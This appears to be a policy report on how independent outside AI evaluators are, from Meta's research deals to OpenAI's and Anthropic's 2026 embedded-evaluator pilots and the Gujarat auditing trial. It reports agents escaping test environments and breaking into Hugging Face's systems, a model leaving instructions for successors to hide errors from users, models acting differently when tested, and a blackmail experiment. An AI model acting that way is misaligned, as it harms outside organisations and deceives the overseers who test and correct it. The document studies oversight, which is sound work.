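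These were good terms because Meta couldn't block publication and the lead academics had the final say on the text of the papers and on the analysis plan, which the team registered in advance. However, Meta and NORC, a research organisation, collected the data, and Meta's staff wrote the code that prepared the raw records for analysis. The academics reviewed that code, and both teams worked on the analysis.

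Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from the inside and wrote about it in *Science*. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but, as Tech Policy Press quotes him, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model. The academics controlled the studies' design, interpretation and framing, but Meta could refuse requests at some points.

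Wagner and several of the researchers told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they asked for and hadn't tried to influence the work. But the work depended on Meta's continued goodwill. Outsiders also have trouble asking for data they don't know exist, so the researchers may still have lacked relevant data.

The first papers, published in July 2023, found that several changes to people's feeds had not reduced political polarisation, and that removing posts shared by other users had reduced people's political knowledge. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wrote that the studies added to evidence that key features of its platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. The academics controlled what the papers said but not what Meta told the public about them, and an essay in Tech Policy Press reports that some of the academics disagreed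 with the company's account.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested what happened when people saw no political advertisements in the last six weeks of the campaign. The result can't rule out an effect from earlier advertising, and a summary can easily omit that limit. The paper appeared in March 2026, more than five years after the election, even though the company cooperated.

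### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It consists of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take specialists hours or days. Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. OpenAI had paid for the work, but the first version of Epoch's paper didn't mention this.

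On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised paper at about the same time. In January 2025, after complaints online, Epoch's associate director Tamay Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Some mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying for them. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

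There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored only about 10%. This doesn't prove that the earlier figure was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. The main harm was to trust, because readers in December saw a remarkable score on a supposedly independent test and had no way to take the funding and access into account.

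FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so a high score helps a developer sell its model. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer will usually prefer a low score. Access to the questions could help the developer get either result, since it could train the model to solve them or to refuse them.

### What developers leave out

Researchers can measure what developers leave out of their reports more easily than they can establish why. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant a report had no evaluation of the subject, and 3 meant it had enough detail for a reader to understand the result. Developers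 averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64.

The comparison is unfair to developers. A developer that didn't mention privacy scored 0 for privacy, but the researchers found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each subject, so they would rarely have included a third party that hadn't reported on it. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the test was.

Developers' reporting has declined in some areas. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for the most recent release in the sample. Across developers, reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Lack of ability is a poor explanation for these declines, because the same companies had reported more before.

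Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that build models. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies leave it out to avoid looking bad. Another said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. Ten interviews are too few to show how widespread these motives are, but the interviewees had little reason to invent them.

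Commercial interest doesn't explain everything. In reports published with a new model, companies and nonprofits both averaged 0.56, while government organisations scored only 0.36. Some interviewees blamed shortages of staff and reliable methods, which would affect any developer.

Third parties can fill only some of the gaps. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered the labour behind data and content moderation, and outsiders had little to add because they didn't know who had done the work or on what terms. The study left out joint evaluations with bodies such as UK AISI, which mostly cover other subjects, such as biological weapons, that developers may report either more fully or less fully.

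### The developers' case

Developers know things about their models that an outsider might need months to learn, such as which earlier version failed and what the engineers changed. They can also afford large tests. A company's money and experience can improve a test, as with the better blinding in sponsored drug trials. Even the Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders can add independence and expertise, so the main dispute is over who decides when to involve them.

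Some restrictions on outsiders are necessary. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without the developer's safeguards, so every extra person with access adds risk. A developer that reviews an evaluator's draft can also stop a working attack from being published. Kalkar and colleagues want outsiders to have much more access, but they agree that developers have legitimate security and commercial concerns. However, a developer can also remove an embarrassing paragraph by calling it sensitive, and readers who never see the paragraph can't judge whether it was.

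Developers also have reasons to want accurate tests. A company that misjudges its chatbot may later face lawsuits, lost customers and expensive repairs. One person told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations let a company make an informed decision about how much risk to accept. Others said companies test especially hard for offensive content because it could damage their reputation.

This incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. If the chatbot insults a customer, the developer will probably hear about it within hours, but if it helps a swindler take a pensioner's savings, she may never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages. A developer that wants an accurate result may also not want to publish it. It could measure the 20% carefully, use it to improve the safeguards, and still advertise the 3%. Companies sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as Anthropic did with its blackmail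 experiment, but they choose which ones to publish.

### Other people's interests

Outsiders also have conflicts of interest, some of which favour alarming results. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it needs the developer's next contract, and a reason to find danger if its donors worry about catastrophe. An evaluator paid a bonus for each failure would be tempted to count every doubtful answer as a failure. On the chatbot's committee, the charity for fraud victims may raise more money when fraud is in the news, and the union may oppose any chatbot that could replace bank staff, however safe it is.

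Critics of the current system have conflicts of interest too. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, and they argue that outside verification should cover everyday business uses as well as catastrophic risks. If legislators agreed, organisations like theirs would have more work. Their argument may still be right, but it deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's argument for lighter rules. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members of their research coalition had contributed to the models or evaluations they studied. Several co-authors work at Hugging Face, but its models averaged only 0.43, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

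A shared outlook can bias evaluators even when no money is involved. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2026 report on third-party assessment, which Kalkar and colleagues quote, Miranda Bogen and two co-authors describe "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often know each other and think alike about AI risk, and the report warns of an ideological "monoculture".

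Agreement among evaluators is less informative when they think alike. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of overlooking a serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three will overlook it is only 2.7% (0.3³). If they all look in the same places and have the same blind spots, the chance could be as high as 30%, and a reader would still see three separate organisations reporting that the model is safe. The same problem would arise with three consumer groups that all dismissed catastrophic risk as a distraction.

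There is much less evidence on non-financial conflicts than on financial ones. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study of specialists' interests, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors recommended routine screening about twice as often (risk ratio 2.10), but the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) is compatible with no difference. Radiologists may also earn money from screening, so the result may partly reflect financial interests. The reviewers conclude that the influence of non-financial conflicts is uncertain.

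Excluding everybody with an opinion would leave few people who know the subject. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views don't determine the findings in advance, but acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. Shares and contracts leave records, but an evaluator may not realise that everyone she consulted has the same assumptions she does. The chatbot's committee could ask each member to say in advance what result would change their mind, which nobody in the air-pollution dispute had to do. A member who can't name one, whether from the developer or the pensioners' association, has probably already decided.

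## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators have access to some of a developer's internal systems, records and staff, so they may find problems that tests of a finished product would miss. Under OpenAI's first agreements, the evaluators can reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI decides which models, records and employees they see, and it can keep some of their evidence out of public reports. Anthropic promised broad access but had settled few of the details when it announced its first evaluator.

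### Six days at OpenAI

The promises followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI.

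According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all on site, each researcher would have had to get through almost 4,000 a day. The researchers therefore gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

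Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, suggests that the study was incomplete. The researchers had been open about its weaknesses, and more time would have solved only part of the problem, because Greenblatt also cited a lack of good methods for understanding what many agents are doing together. The investigation still gave the public an outside account of an embarrassing failure, although OpenAI had decided how long the researchers could stay.

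Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and some risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use. Tests are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, was hoping to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but the argument is sound whoever does the evaluating.

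### What the companies promised

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that AI companies should slow the progress of their models, and he pledged to have independent evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" to its systems. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion column, adds that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control, and that OpenAI also called for editorial independence.

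"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because a payroll clerk and a model trainer at the same company can see very different things. In October, METR suggested a better standard, that evaluators should ideally have the same access as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to the code that trains the model.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on 18 September calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted, at a minimum, companies building the most advanced models not to own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. A developer could meet all these conditions and still choose which records the evaluator sees.

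OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could use, but it's harder to defend when the finding is that an earlier test was misleading.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a document at the White House in which, according to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge was voluntary, and a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who never entered its offices. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

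### The dismissals in October

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The dismissed employees also said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators.

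OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and gave a different reason. A spokesperson said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. The company also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising the contracts.

Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. A company has to protect its secrets, and an evaluator might learn more from a workplace with clear rules than from one with none. But employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may tell an evaluator less than the rules allow, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

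### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports which of them OpenAI will pay.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on the work | Does OpenAI pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods | Yes |
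| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and how well its monitors catch it | One large training run at first; OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of the monitor tests | No, though it may accept computing credits |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training are good enough | Selected tests and a handful of models | No, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

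METR seems to have the most freedom to choose what to look for. OpenAI picked the training run, its largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, examine saved versions of the model and design experiments to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

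Goodfire has a different job, which is to help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. It will do this with its tools for interpretability, its specialism, which is the study of how a model works internally. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this arrangement to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much reason to trust them.

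### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Together they will have roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigators. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

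The concern is plausible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model began, during training, to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors from the user.

For each agreed question, Apollo can see relevant code and training data, records of the model's reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, though Apollo may be unable to check whether OpenAI keeps to this.

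Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names. For example, if an engineer who hasn't been selected wants to tell an Apollo evaluator that one of OpenAI's monitors was off for a week, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation.

Before Apollo could publish the engineer's information, OpenAI would have to confirm it in a formal attestation, or Apollo would have to establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects readers from office rumours and employees' mistakes, but asking for an attestation may reveal who gave the evaluator the information.

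Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. For example, readers might learn that a monitor had failed but not see the logs that prove it. Apollo has the right to explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without this right, a heavily edited report could look complete.

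### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about what the organisation can't do. The pilot will run for six weeks, from early December through the holidays to around mid-January. Transluce's staff can read models' raw written reasoning, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents that set out OpenAI's case for a model's safety. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

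Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this won't harm OpenAI if it grants reasonable requests, and it will let readers judge any refusals for themselves.

A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released, even though it will study at least one. If it found that the internal model deceived its testers and a released model didn't, the public report could include only the second result. Embedded evaluators are supposed to help with dangers that appear before release, but the public will learn least from Transluce about those dangers.

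The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety work for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce first raises disputes over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. This makes the committee the evaluators' most important reader inside OpenAI. It can compare the full and public versions, but outsiders can't see how carefully it compares them.

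OpenAI had a lot at stake in such reports when it announced the pilots. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company that same week, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A damaging report could help the other side in a lawsuit, but a company that obviously censored its evaluators might look worse in court.

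### Money, jobs and future access

A company can pay an evaluator without breaching the conditions in the researchers' September letter, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. An evaluator that refuses payment can still have a conflict of interest. Transluce isn't taking a fee, but it intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, though the details aren't final. Infobae reports that this later work would examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That question is more valuable than the first assessment's, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

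OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period typically stops people from moving between an evaluator and the company it assesses for a set time, to discourage lenient reports written in the hope of a job. It may do little about larger temptations, such as an acquisition offer. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. To its credit, Goodfire turned OpenAI down, apparently because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

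### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies the evaluator as Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which will let them watch models in training, follow development and deployment decisions, and speak directly to staff.

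This is broader than what OpenAI agreed with Apollo or Transluce, but it is a general description rather than a list of terms. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were undecided and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Critics have more to object to in OpenAI's terms partly because its assessors have published so many of them.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, ten times the annual budget of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Few nonprofits could match that, and the money could pay for much longer and more varied tests. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

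Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture would fail the letter's second condition unless that business is too small to count as significant. If it wrote a harsh report, Accenture could lose sales as well as the evaluation contract, though a company with so many clients could survive those losses more easily than a small evaluator.

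ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is non-exclusive and that the company promised to name other evaluators within weeks. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR was already investigating incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems.

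David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that METR is independent, because it has connections to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund its work, but that doesn't address concerns about friendship or shared beliefs. If Anthropic used both organisations, Accenture's commercial interest and METR's social ties might at least bias them in different ways.

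### Have the companies kept their promises?

OpenAI's first agreements don't give evaluators employee-like access in any ordinary sense. Transluce says so about its own pilot. Apollo called for employee-equivalent access in September, but accepted much less in November and described the pilot as a first step. The agreements may well satisfy the White House pledge, which OpenAI cites. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but doesn't think the company has met Altman's commitment.

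NPR interviewed other critics for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

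OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

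Ahmad and the critics could both be right, because evaluators can have deep access to a few models but narrow access to the company. An evaluator who wants to know whether a test detects deception can work mostly with the model, the test and the transcripts. But evidence of whether managers ignored a warning is more likely to be in messages and conversations that evaluators, like Meta's academic partners, may not know to ask for.

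Unrestricted access to Slack would be a lot to ask, since staff may also use it to discuss pay, illness and legal advice. OpenAI could instead let evaluators search the channels where staff discuss the models being assessed, with a record of anything it excludes. It could also publish the rules for contacting evaluators, including a clear promise not to punish employees who follow them. That would help whether or not the dismissed researchers are right about why they lost their jobs.

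### Who holds the four decisions?

OpenAI has kept most of the control over what the evaluators examine. It chose to start with how models behave during training and internal use, so none of the four assessments would test whether a released chatbot helps scammers. METR can choose its questions within one training run, and Apollo's questions closely follow its own research interests. Apollo also recommends that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This makes it clear what would count as failure, but dangers the developer has made no claim about can go untested.

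The evaluators can choose many of their methods, but only for the models, records and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. METR can search for unexpected behaviour, which is an improvement on running tests that a developer wrote in advance. An evaluator that needs another model or more staff interviews partway through has to ask OpenAI for them.

The evaluators are most independent when interpreting results. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, and Transluce has editorial control of its report. Goodfire's role is less clear because it helps OpenAI's researchers fix the problems it finds. Nobody else has to accept these interpretations, and Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to delay or change a model because of a bad result.

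**Reporting.** The evaluators write the reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material and, in Transluce's case, can keep all results about internal models private. Evaluators can at least say when these restrictions have weakened their conclusions. The September announcement of Anthropic's work with Accenture left most of the four decisions open.

The published accounts of these agreements mention no role for affected groups. The Safety and Security Committee represents the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the assessors are technical specialists who don't answer to the public. Anthropic counts Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, but those businesses are Accenture's clients and didn't choose it to speak for them.

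The pensioners' association probably couldn't help METR search thousands of training records, but Hugging Face could help test whether agents stay within their permitted environment, because it was the target of the attack. Its staff could tell evaluators which early signs they noticed and which they missed, without access to OpenAI's models.

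## Which rules can protect outside judgement?

OpenAI chose its own evaluators and decided what each of them could see. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had similar power over their pollution auditors. In 2009, a randomised trial removed that power from about half of the participating factories. The trial is the strongest known evidence that new rules can make outside evaluators more accurate. No comparable experiment is known in AI, but there are several detailed proposals for rules, and a few American states have passed laws.

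### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. An auditor visits a plant three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The court's safeguards included a rule that an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still hired and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

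Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The plants had no warning of these "back-checks".
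- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, to see how often ordinary auditors filed false reports. At these plants, 56% of the back-check readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported that about 85% were. The new rules cut this 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just due to better auditors joining the trial.

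Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It usually threatened to close those that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but rarely did so for small violations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also affect the average. Capping the top 1% of readings lowered the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, so the evidence on honest reporting is stronger than the evidence on pollution.

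The trial measured only the combined effect of the rules, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. Back-checks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find clients, and auditors may simply keep the extra money from a higher fee if nobody checks their work. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution jumped when it began. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

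The blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that auditors chosen by the firms they audit were a "straw-man" comparison, because some Indian states already assigned independent auditors to small engineering projects. That makes the result less surprising but hardly less relevant to AI, where developers still choose most of their evaluators. The blog also conceded that the trial created momentum for reform. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require auditors to be assigned randomly. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, adds that the regulator acted on the advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

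For the invented chatbot, a central fund could assign the evaluator, pay a flat fee, and have a second team repeat 40 of the 200 prompts without warning. If the true failure rate is 20%, the second team should find about eight failures, so an evaluator who reported only one among the same 40 would need to explain the difference. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary, so the second team should also regrade the first team's saved conversations before accusing anyone.

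Other parts of the problem are harder to solve this way. In Gujarat, the authorities had already decided which pollutants to measure and what limits to apply. Back-checks can show that an evaluator measured badly, but not that it measured the wrong thing. If the first team tested only single messages, the team checking its work would do the same. Gujarat's regulator could also penalise plants, whereas a developer may face no penalty for a bad result.

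### Conditions that evaluators want

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published the researchers' letter of September 2026 on embedded evaluators. Besides restricting evaluators' business ties, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to:

- embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them say where they disagree
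- allow them to contact the board without going through management, and limit the time for removing confidential material from reports
- protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding
- give them the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff

These conditions would prevent many of the problems with OpenAI's first agreements. They would do less to address evaluators' interest in repeat business. They ban payment that depends on the findings but still let a developer choose and pay its evaluator, so an evaluator on a flat fee can still hope for another contract. The letter calls for funding that would continue after an unwelcome report, but doesn't say who should provide it.

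The conditions are also voluntary. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted much narrower access at OpenAI. That was a reasonable choice, since a limited assessment can still find something. But it shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when the company can invite another one. SecureBio says its principles expand on AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard, but evaluators can't make a developer agree to the standard.

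**Testing specific claims.** Apollo turns a developer's general assurance into statements that evidence could contradict. According to Mowshowitz, one of the four statements in its pilot at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Using such specific statements makes it harder for a developer to call a model "safe" without saying what "safe" means.

Claims about training require evidence from training, so Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which evaluators examine intermediate versions of a model, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that offers only the finished product would fail this assessment at the start. Somebody outside the company should also be able to add claims. The chatbot's developer is unlikely to volunteer the claim that "a fraudster can't get a usable script in an afternoon",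 but the pensioners' association might well ask for it.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, lists seven matters to settle before an assessment begins: its scope, how evaluators gather information, how long they stay, when they come, the terms of engagement, what they disclose, and how they escalate a concern. Its main recommendations are continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. Continuous access would make it harder for a developer to hide a problem until the evaluators had left. Evaluators could omit information clearly outside the agreed scope, unless that would obscure a material safety concern.

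**Grading how thorough a check was.** *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The public could use these grades to distinguish a brief review from a thorough one, even if companies advertised both as an "independent audit". A grade would help readers only if someone other than the developer awarded it.

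**Protecting uninvited researchers.** All these proposals concern evaluators who have an agreement with the developer. Legal safe harbours would protect people who don't. Longpre and colleagues found that companies had suspended outside researchers' accounts. In 2024, they asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows published rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend the accounts used for it. Independent bodies such as universities would help decide who qualifies for the account protection.

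With both promises, a consumer group could ask the chatbot for 200 fraud scripts without risking its account or a lawsuit. A fraudster could also claim to be a researcher, so the rules would need a way to check who is asking and what they do with the answers. Safe harbours let outsiders choose the question, which contracts with developers often prevent, but they don't give anyone access to unreleased models or internal records.

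### A fund, a recorded plan and an arbitrator

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed or designated outside body that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues set out a detailed scheme for IVOs in November 2026. Its basic principle is to divide power so that no single party writes the rules, applies them and checks its own work.

Lawmakers would first decide which uses of AI need outside verification, based on factors like how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the affected people are. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, but only the screening might need an IVO. IVOs would not decide which risks deserve regulation, so their own beliefs about AI would have less influence.

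Each evaluation would begin with a form of pre-registration, in which the IVO would record its question, the version of the system, the intended use, the people affected, the methods, and the evidence it needs for a conclusion. It could change this plan later only if it documented and justified the change. A separate oversight body would check whether the IVO had asked for a proportionate amount of information.

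Companies would pay compulsory, sliding-scale fees into a shared fund. The oversight body would decide which IVOs qualify, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay one for each evaluation. IVOs would bid by submitting their plans, and a committee would compare prices only among the bids that were good enough. A company could object to an IVO because of a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but couldn't pick its own. The fund would pay the IVO as it completed each stage of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

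Compulsory fees already pay for other kinds of oversight in the United States. Listed companies fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues contrast these with Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals about the removal of posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so the company can't take the money back after an unwelcome decision, but the trust still relies on Meta for further funding.

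The scheme lets the fund assign work by rotation or by competition between qualified bidders, whereas Duflo and colleagues drew lots in Gujarat. Competition may find the best team for an unusual system, but a committee that chooses winners can develop favourites. The fund could combine competition with random selection by rejecting weak bids and then drawing lots among the rest. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. These tests could be similar to back-checks.

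A developer that refused to hand over records of earlier failures would have to propose an alternative, such as letting the IVO read them on a secure computer. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent because it lets companies propose different data when researchers request access. Binding arbitration would differ greatly from OpenAI's pilots, where the company decides on requests for more access.

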